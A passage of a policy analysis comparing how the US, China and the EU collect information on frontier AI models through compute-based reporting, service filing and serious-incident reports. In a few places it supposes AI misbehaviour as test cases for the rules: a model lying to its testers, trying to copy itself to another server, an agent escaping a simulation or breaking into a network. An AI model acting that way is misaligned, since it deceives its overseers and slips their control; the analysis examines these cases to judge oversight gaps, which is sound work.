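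The AI duty would apply when a provider knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The order required the report to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and allowed the government to infer it from a provider's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider that saw a foreign customer rent tens of thousands of chips for two months would therefore find it hard to claim that it did not know.

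A foreign company that resold US cloud services would have to send equivalent reports to its US supplier, which would pass them to the Commerce Department. If the reseller refused, the supplier would have to stop it from selling the service.

The order's interim test for foreign customers was narrower than the one for US developers and would have missed many runs. A US developer had to report if either its model or its cluster was over the threshold. A foreign customer's model counted only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The customer could have rented 50,000 H100s for 58 days and stayed outside the test. BIS proposed a more flexible definition, with technical conditions that the Secretary of Commerce would publish and update.

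The scheme covered only foreign customers because Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to foreign threats during a declared national emergency. In his message to Congress, published as *House Document 118-75*, he presented the cloud provisions as a response to the continuing emergency over malicious cyber activity. A US startup renting the same chips would have given its name and payment details to its cloud provider, but under this proposal the provider would have had no duty to tell the government about the training run.

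Comments on the proposal ranged from partial support to opposition. Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET wrote in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* that the identity checks were an important step despite their limitations. They advised BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. This concern is reasonable, since a customer can avoid a US report by using a cloud provider in another country. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) with the aim of keeping malicious foreign actors off US clouds but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some earlier commenters had told BIS that the people it most wanted to find are good at getting past identity checks.

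The internet infrastructure trade association i2Coalition (2024) went further, writing that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm a wide range of companies, the privacy of internet users and ultimately national security. This objection has some force, because BIS would have applied the identity checks even to services such as content delivery networks and domain name resolution, which have little to do with training AI. The objection is weaker against the AI reports, because very few customers could have rented enough computing power to trigger one.

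### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

The reporting requirement for US developers depended on whether the Defense Production Act gave the government the power to demand this information. The legal publication Lawfare explains that section 4.2 relied on Title VII, which contains the Act's authority to gather information, and not on Title I, its core power of compulsion. On this basis, the Commerce Department could require a company to answer its questions. Biden did not use the Act's best-known powers, which allow a president to tell companies what to build or whom to supply in the name of national defence.

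The government's case begins with the text of the Defense Production Act, which authorises the president to obtain information and require reports, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security.

BIS then had to connect AI models to the defence industry. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need more capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. BIS also argued that adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons, so the government would need to know about dangerous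 capabilities to decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

Critics thought the order stretched the Defense Production Act from a law about production into one about safety. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told a House hearing in March 2024 that the president lacked the authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said the order would let the government surveil an entire industry for risks unrelated to production, the Act's purpose. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union accepted that the Act was useful in real crises but saw the AI order as one of several novel expansions. The group wanted Congress to consider reforms before renewing the president's powers.

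The disagreement is partly about which questions BIS would ask. Questions about how many chips a company owns, or how it protects its weights, are fairly close to those in an ordinary BIS industry survey, which usually covers employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. A question about whether a chatbot could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon is much less like them, and BIS needed its argument about countermeasures to bring it within the Act. The critics also had a point about precedent, because armed forces use the products of almost every industry, and the same reasoning could support permanent quarterly reports from many of them.

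The government probably had the better argument on the text alone, at least for the questions about computing power and security, because the Act gives the president wide discretion over what information is necessary. Its authority to ask about safety tests was more doubtful. The dispute seems never to have reached a court, and the large AI companies had little reason to sue over a few hundred hours of paperwork a year.

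The choice of statute also limited who could read the reports. Section 705 of the Act prohibits the government from publishing confidential business information collected in this way unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. This addressed the companies' worry about trade secrets, but meant that the public and outside researchers would learn nothing directly from the reports.

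### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The quarterly reporting rule appears never to have taken effect. Comments closed on 11 October 2024. An entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, based on a copy from 15 November, about two months before the revocation, still listed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal. Trump's order then removed the instruction BIS had based the rule on. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only round of compelled reporting under section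 4.2 that BIS has described publicly.

The revocation did not change either statute behind the two proposals. BIS had received its power to survey industry through an older order, Executive Order 13603, and the Defense Production Act remained in force, extended through September 2026, according to Lawfare. In principle, the Commerce Department could have sent AI companies another survey in 2025 without Executive Order 14110. The 2021 order also provided a separate basis for the identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but not for the requirement to report those customers' training runs.

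It is unclear what happened to the answers from the 2024 survey, or whether any official used them to make a decision. BIS may still hold them, and other agencies may have read them, but the proposed rule set no period for keeping the information. In September 2024 BIS was still asking the public how it should collect and store such sensitive data. At best, the government had confidential information about what some companies were planning in early 2024, and no federal rule required those companies to update it.

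## China's filing of algorithms and generative AI services

China's filing system began operating 20 months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and it is still growing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs it with its provincial offices. A company must file when it offers the public a service that could influence opinion, regardless of how much computing power went into the model.

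### Three sets of rules

The first rules, in force since 1 March 2022, cover recommendation algorithms, such as those that rank search results or choose the next video. Under the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must file within ten working days of launch. It submits its name, the type of algorithm, the field of application, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish it. The provider must display the number on its website or app and report any change within ten working days. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but a provider that fails to file is fined only if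 it refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious.

The second set covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or edits text, voices, images, video or virtual scenes. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in effect since January 2023, extend filing to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. They also require app stores to check whether a service has filed, so the CAC doesn't have to find every unfiled service itself. The CAC publishes these filings in batches. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) reports 487 new algorithms in one batch.

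The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) introduced specific rules for generative AI in August 2023. They require providers whose services can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 procedure. An earlier draft would have required a security assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

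In practice, companies have to file a generative AI service before launching it, although the Interim Measures set no filing deadline of their own and the 2022 procedure allows filing after launch. Mondaq's guide for businesses, *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), treats filing as a step to complete before the product goes online.

### Which services have to file

The test of influence on opinion comes from an older CAC rule on security assessments. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide to algorithm filing by the lawyers 王 and 杨, reports that the rule lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and mini-programs, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could mobilise people for a particular activity. The two lawyers find that the authorities read this broadly, and they advise companies to assume that almost any information service for the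 public could qualify. The change from the draft may therefore have exempted fewer services than its wording suggests.

China has two procedures for generative AI. A company that offers its own model to the public files the service with the central CAC. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has filed completes a lighter procedure, which the CAC calls registration, at a local office. Mondaq describes a company that added a filed model to its product and thought the model developer's filing was enough. Local inspectors told it to complete the procedure for its own product.

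The boundary between the two procedures is unclear when a company modifies a model. Writing prompts or connecting the model to a document database usually does not change its status. Substantial retraining may create a new model that needs its own filing, but no public rule defines how much retraining is substantial. A company that offers the public an unfiled open-source model running on its own servers would normally have to file.

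The Interim Measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company therefore does not have to file a chatbot that only its employees use, however capable it is.

### How a new chatbot gets its filing number

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own chatbot and wants to open it to the public. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to filing and registration, describes the process:

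1. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and obtains the filing form.
2. It carries out its own security assessment.
3. It submits the form and the assessment report, with information on the model's functions, algorithm and training data. It adds the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the chatbot. If the chatbot fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
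5. The provincial office passes the application to the central CAC, which reviews the documents a second time and does its own technical review.
6. If the chatbot passes, it receives a filing number and a place on the public list. If it fails at this stage, the company has to start the filing again.

The company also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its added moderation switched on and one without, so officials can see the model's unfiltered answers. This is an advantage over Executive Order 14110, under which the US government received only the developer's own report of its tests.

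The 30-working-day limit applies to algorithm filing, and the Guangzhou guide gives no timetable for the longer process. Apple's experience suggests the longer process can be slow. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), a report on the filing numbers of Chinese iPhones, says Apple Intelligence completed its filing on 8 July 2026. The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the application date, Apple waited almost 13 months. Apple may not be typical, because it is a foreign company with a prominent product.

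### The tests of training data and answers

The company's own assessment follows a technical standard. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published an early version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Zhipu AI and others helped to draft. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The figures below are from the 2024 version and may differ in the national standard.

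| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with keywords and classifiers | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, checked three ways (people, keywords, classifiers) | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable each time |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
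| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. In the last test in the table, the questions a chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses every political question.

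The pass marks are averages across all the risks, so they are a weak check on any single one. A bank of 2,000 test questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all 25 and still pass if it failed no more than 75 of the others. That may be tolerable for a standard on everyday content, but it would be a poor way to test whether a chatbot would help with weapons.

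A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. If it does its own, at least three responsible people sign the report, though one person may sign in two capacities. The report may conclude that the service meets only some of the requirements. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which introduces a translation of the national standard, expresses doubt that the state can enforce the standard's stricter provisions, because Chinese developers are competing with one another and replace their models quickly. Under the 2024 version, a company had to reassess a model internally after an important update.

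### What the register contains

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions. These are the latest official figures, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
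| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The earlier figures are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). ABC Color points out that the figures count services rather than models or companies. One company can file several services.

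Registrations more than doubled in ten months, probably in part because of enforcement. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign, with failure to file or register among its first targets. According to Mondaq, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many companies had failed to file.

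The public sees much less than the regulator. People can look up a service and its filing number, and an app that is already online must name the model it uses. A company that files an algorithm also publishes a description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The self-assessment report is a separate document, and officials must keep commercial secrets confidential.

### Filing by service compared with reporting by compute

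The Chinese system and Executive Order 14110 would have collected information about largely different sets of systems.

| Case | China's filing rules | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on the company's own model, trained with 10^24 operations | Company files before launch | No report |
| Public app that calls a filed model | Company registers | No report |
| Public chatbot on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Company files before launch | Developer reports the run while planning it |
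| The same large model, used only by employees | No filing | Developer reports the run while planning it |

A trigger based on the service is easier to enforce than one based on training compute, because inspectors and app stores can see that a chatbot is available and check for its filing number, but they can't see how much compute was used to train it. Hadfield and colleagues wanted customers to do a similar check. A service-based trigger also doesn't need updating as chips become cheaper, and it covers small models, which can still do a lot of ordinary harm.

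For frontier AI, the filing system has two large drawbacks. Companies file when they are ready to launch, so the state gets no advance notice of training runs and may never learn of models kept in-house. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had asked for registration to begin during development. The CAC also has to find the few frontier models among some 2,200 entries, many of them apps built on other companies' models. BIS, by comparison, expected at most 15 companies to report.

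### What the state learns about dangerous capabilities

TC260 addressed frontier risks in one clause of the 2024 standard, where it told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The clause has no accompanying test. It is in chapter 4, while the required assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, and none of the 31 risks mentions these capabilities by name. A company could therefore complete the assessment without finding out whether its model can write malware.

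Officials could examine a model themselves, using test accounts without the added moderation. The Interim Measures also let them inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. Officials may do this for the most capable models, but the published rules don't require them to. These powers also don't cover a stronger model that the provider hasn't offered to the public.

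A proposed measure would add an outside check before there is any service to file. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies published a draft on ethics reviews for AI. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, an overview of that year's developments, the draft would require a second review by experts for certain kinds of research and development, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems.

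China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective from 2026, to add an article on AI. Under the article, the state will strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, reads it as a statement of principle that imposes no direct duty on most companies.

The AI rules that took effect in July 2026 cover services that simulate human interaction, not frontier risks. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview, describes the regulatory system as largely complete with these rules. A general AI law could still add duties for frontier developers. In July, the government's planning agency said it would speed up drafting of the law, according to Merits & Tree's legal newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

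### When AI misbehaviour counts as a cybersecurity incident

The CAC's detailed rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that existing laws contained the main duties to report, and that the new measures set out how to classify and report incidents. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* explains that the measures apply to anyone who builds or operates a network in mainland China or provides services through one.

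The reporting duty starts with "relatively large" incidents. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of one that affects the personal information of more than a million people. An ordinary company has four hours after learning of such an incident to report it to the provincial CAC office.

According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or the data and applications in them, with negative effects on the country, society or economy. The cause can be an attack, a software defect or a human factor. If an AI agent deleted a large company's customer records by mistake, the company would probably have to report it, provided the damage was serious enough. This should also apply to an agent that only employees use, because the duty falls on network operators whether or not they offer AI to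 the public. The CAC could therefore learn from an incident report about an internal system that never appeared in its register.

They would not cover near misses, such as a model that lies to its testers or tries and fails to copy itself to another server, because neither harms a network or data. They would also not cover a chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon, since the harm is not to a network.

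The Interim Measures cover part of this last case. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through its service must keep records and report it to the authorities, and must also report any illegal content it discovers. The authorities would probably learn of the weapons case this way, but only if the provider noticed it and the service was open to the public.

TC260 added a guide to emergencies at generative AI services in September 2025. According to Mondaq, providers should immediately report certain serious incidents, such as grave violations of socialist core values or large data leaks. The conditions for immediate reporting include five occurrences within 24 hours, more than 10,000 affected users or a possible harmful effect on society. The guide again focuses on content and data, and a model's deception of its developer would not fit well into its categories.

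### A registry, a content-control tool, or both

Outside observers have tended to see the filing system as a way to control speech. Just before the 2022 rules, TechNode (2022) reported that the CAC was emphasising firmer control over companies that could influence public opinion. ABC Color still describes filing as part of Beijing's system of information control. The text of the rules strongly supports this reading. Influence on public opinion triggers the filing requirement, political content comes first in the list of risks, and the 2024 standard requires companies to keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

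Chinese lawyers more often treat filing as a regulatory procedure with practical consequences for businesses. Mondaq stresses that the system no longer exists only on paper and that the regulator wants to know which apps use which models. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025), an article on the problems of algorithm filing, treats filing as an attempt at "agile governance" that balances safety with innovation, but criticises its unclear limits on what companies must submit and its weak public disclosure.

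The legal nature of filing is also disputed. Under the 2022 rules, the authorities must accept a complete set of documents, which makes filing look like a simple notification. But a new generative AI service has to pass two rounds of review before it gets a number, which is hard to distinguish from licensing. 刘 argues for treating algorithm filing as an administrative fact, which would presumably put it closer to record-keeping than to permission.

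The filing system gives the state a large, current record of public AI services and their operators, which it probably collects mainly to control the content those services produce. The CAC could fairly easily use the same process to check for dangerous capabilities by adding questions on cyberattacks and weapons and scoring the answers separately. Extending the system to internal models would be harder because the Interim Measures expressly exclude them.

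## The EU AI Act: notification of models and reports of serious incidents

Under the EU AI Act, training compute determines which models get the closest attention, as under Executive Order 14110, and most duties begin when a company launches a product, as in China. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must notify the European Commission of their largest models and report serious incidents involving them. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, receives the notifications and reports. US and Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones if they place a model on the EU market, which means making it available there commercially for the first time, free or for payment.

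### Which models a developer has to notify

The European Commission uses one compute threshold to identify general-purpose models and a higher one for notification. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer has to document the model for the authorities and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models between the two thresholds, such as Qwen3-8B, do not have to notify anyone.

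The Act's notification requirement applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. In a Q&A on the Act, the European Commission said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

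The threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training, so a developer has to add the compute used for pre-training and reinforcement learning. The BIS proposal left unclear whether developers had to do this.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Few companies use nearly that much compute for fine-tuning, so the rule exempts many small businesses from the paperwork. But a developer can remove a model's safeguards with far less training, and the AI Office would receive no notification of the modified model.

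The legal test changes as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold is fixed until the Commission amends it. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

### Two weeks from when the developer knows

*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

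The second half of that sentence matters a great deal for large clusters. On the Commission's assumptions for an H100 chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips performs about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second. It would pass the threshold in

10^25 ÷ (4.9 × 10^19) ≈ 2 × 10^5 seconds, or about 2.3 days

The two-week deadline runs from when the developer knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, so a company that settles its plans in January for a run in March has to notify in January or early February. If the two weeks ran only from when the model crossed the threshold, the developer could wait until training had used about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

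Outsiders have difficulty establishing when a developer knew that its model would reach the compute threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. This is reasonable because developers have to reserve chips in advance, a point also made in the Act's recitals. A developer that made its estimate on the first day of training would still have two weeks to notify the Commission. On 100,000 chips, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes less than 12 days, so a developer that used the full two weeks would send the notice after the run had finished. On 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 117 days and would be about 12% complete at the deadline.

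Even so, the AI Office should normally hear about a new model earlier than the CAC, which receives a filing when a service is ready to launch. The EU deadline is better than the quarterly BIS rule for runs that a company decides on at short notice. The BIS rule would have given more warning of runs planned half a year ahead, if the company included them in its next quarterly notice.

### Contesting the classification and designation by the Commission

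A developer can submit arguments with its notification that its model, although over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must base these arguments on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

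This right should become more useful as frontier models advance. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the largest in the world in 2023, but by late 2026 it might be well behind the most advanced models, and its developer could argue that it no longer meets the legal test. However, a developer that notifies before training has no finished model to evaluate, so it would have to base its argument on forecasts or on results from similar models.

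If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that the developer hasn't notified, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, go beyond compute. A model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, according to a European Commission FAQ on AI agents. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

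The Commission could in principle designate a small model with dangerous capabilities, which a rule based only on compute would miss, but it would first have to find out that the model exists.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of the beginning of December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published a list or announced any designation. Its online text of Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list.

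The AI Office presumably knows which developers have notified it, but when a company says nothing, the public can't tell whether it has notified a model, successfully contested the model's classification or ignored the duty to notify. Trade secrets may be a good reason to keep a model still in training off a public list, since its existence could interest competitors, but they are a weak reason to omit a model that millions of people already use. China's public list gives few details about each service, but customers can at least check whether a service is on it.

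### What the model report adds

A notification only has to include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The AI Office therefore learns roughly how large a model is, but little about what it can do. Developers have to document much more, but they don't have to share most of it until an authority asks for it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

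The Code's safety chapter requires a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model with systemic risk. The main contents are:

- a description of the model, including its architecture, its capabilities, how the company developed it and how the company expects people to use it;
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
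- the results of its risk assessment, with random samples of the model's answers in the most important tests, and a description of the safeguards;
- any reports from independent external evaluators.

The company must give the AI Office this report by the time it places the model on the market. In some cases it can submit the full report up to 15 working days later if it first supplies an interim version. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

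The model report covers many of the questions that BIS would have had to ask one by one. A regulator can use the sample answers to judge whether a test was any good, which a score alone does not allow. The AI Office still has to rely largely on tests that the developer chose and ran, and it gets the results only at launch. The Bengio group had criticised this kind of late reporting.

### What counts as a serious incident

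The second duty begins when something goes wrong. A "serious incident", as the European Commission's *Article 3* defines it, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
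- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition requires that harm or an infringement has happened, so it excludes near misses and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. The Bengio group wanted developers to report such capabilities as incidents.

The infrastructure category is narrow because the disruption has to be irreversible. If an AI agent caused a blackout and engineers restored power the next morning, the developer could argue that this category did not apply, though the blackout might still count as harm to health or property. The fundamental-rights category is much broader. EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, so an incident in which an agent exposed thousands of medical records might well fall into this category even without physical damage.

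Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The law doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be before a provider must report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted this after OpenAI had formally reported one incident involving its agents but not another.

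### Deadlines and contents of a report

Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days. The Code sets one for each type of harm, and these deadlines closely resemble those in Article 73, which covers a separate group of AI systems classed as high-risk under the Act. The Code's deadlines are from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and those for high-risk systems are from the European Commission's *Article 73*.

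| | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
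| Widespread infringement affecting several EU countries | No separate category | 2 days |
| Main recipient | AI Office | National market surveillance authorities |

The five-day category is the most important addition for frontier AI. Article 3 doesn't mention cybersecurity, so without this category a developer whose weights were stolen, or whose agent broke into another company's servers, might argue that none of the four listed harms had occurred.

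Suppose an agent built on a released model breaks into a company's network, and the developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved. The Code's procedure would then run as follows:

1. By 6 March, the developer sends an initial report. This gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the developer's response. The developer can also recommend what the authorities should do. It has to report what it knows and say what is missing.
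2. Every four weeks, it sends an update until the incident is over. Here the first would be due on 3 April.
3. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 April, it has 60 days, until 19 June, to send a final report. This adds an analysis of the root cause, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any failed safeguards.

This is close to what Wei and Heim recommended for severe incidents. The final report must also include any connected patterns the developer has found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss from the report on a later accident, but the developer doesn't have to report the near miss separately.

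In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports and told providers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The statement is also weaker than the safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues proposed, because it doesn't prevent the AI Office from using a report as a reason to investigate. Act legal also criticises the template for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

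### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The company reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, although the AI Office receives the reports for some systems. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission immediately. Before telling the authorities, a company may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

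Governments will learn little about frontier AI from Article 73's reporting duty for now. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from those requirements, but it should take practical effect on the same dates because it covers only high-risk systems.

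The postponement does not affect Article 55, so a developer of a frontier model already has to report serious incidents. A company that uses the model in hiring software will probably not have to until December 2027.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but it did not open a consultation on a draft until 26 September. In the draft, the European Commission (2025) stated that the guidance did not deal with the separate duty for general-purpose models, though the draft would have been a good place to explain what "serious incident" means for them.

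### A definition for systems and a duty for models

The first problem in the text is that it defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI *system*, but the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to the provider of a *model*. According to the Commission's FAQ, which quotes the Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

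Article 55 is best read as requiring a provider to report a serious incident in any system that contains its model, if the model played a part. On the most literal reading, a model alone could never have a serious incident, so the duty would be close to meaningless, which lawmakers can't have intended. The Code follows the broader reading, since reports under it cover the model's involvement and the outputs that led to the harm.

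Most incidents with AI agents fit this reading. The Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system. A chatbot with access to a browser or command line should therefore qualify, whether the developer built it as a product or for its own staff.

Two cases are harder. The first is an incident in another company's product. If a software firm builds a medical advice service on a frontier model and a patient dies after following its advice, the firm will probably learn about the death before the model's developer does. The developer can report only what it learns from customers, users or journalists, or from monitoring traffic if the service runs on the developer's servers. If the model's weights are public and the firm runs its own copy, the developer may never find out.

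The second is the theft of model weights. Thieves could copy the weights from a storage server while every AI system kept working normally. The Code treats this as a reportable breach with a five-day deadline, but a company that hadn't signed the Code could argue that it had no duty to report the theft, because no system had malfunctioned and no listed harm had followed. A government would surely want to know about the theft of a frontier model, and the duty to report it would be better placed in the law than in a voluntary code.

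### Testing before a model reaches the market

The second problem is probably more serious. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the developer places the model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception. Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities during this period, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off, so it is a likely time for an accident. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' view that this exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

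Other provisions are hard to reconcile with such a wide exemption. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The notification deadline can pass before training ends, and the Commission's FAQ says that providers must notify the Commission "when developing" a model with systemic risk. These provisions would have little effect if the Act did not apply to unreleased models. The Code's incident commitments also cover a model's whole life, including the time before release.

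The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. It seems strained to argue that an agent turns a simulation into a real-world test by escaping from it, because the definition describes a deliberate trial of the system for its intended purpose, and the developer meant to keep the agent inside the simulation.

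The Commission would struggle to fine a company for failing to report an event during an activity that the law expressly excludes. The exemption is therefore likely to matter most in a dispute with a company that hasn't signed the Code. A signatory's commitment to report may be enough in practice, although a signatory that wanted to avoid reporting could still rely on the text of the Act.

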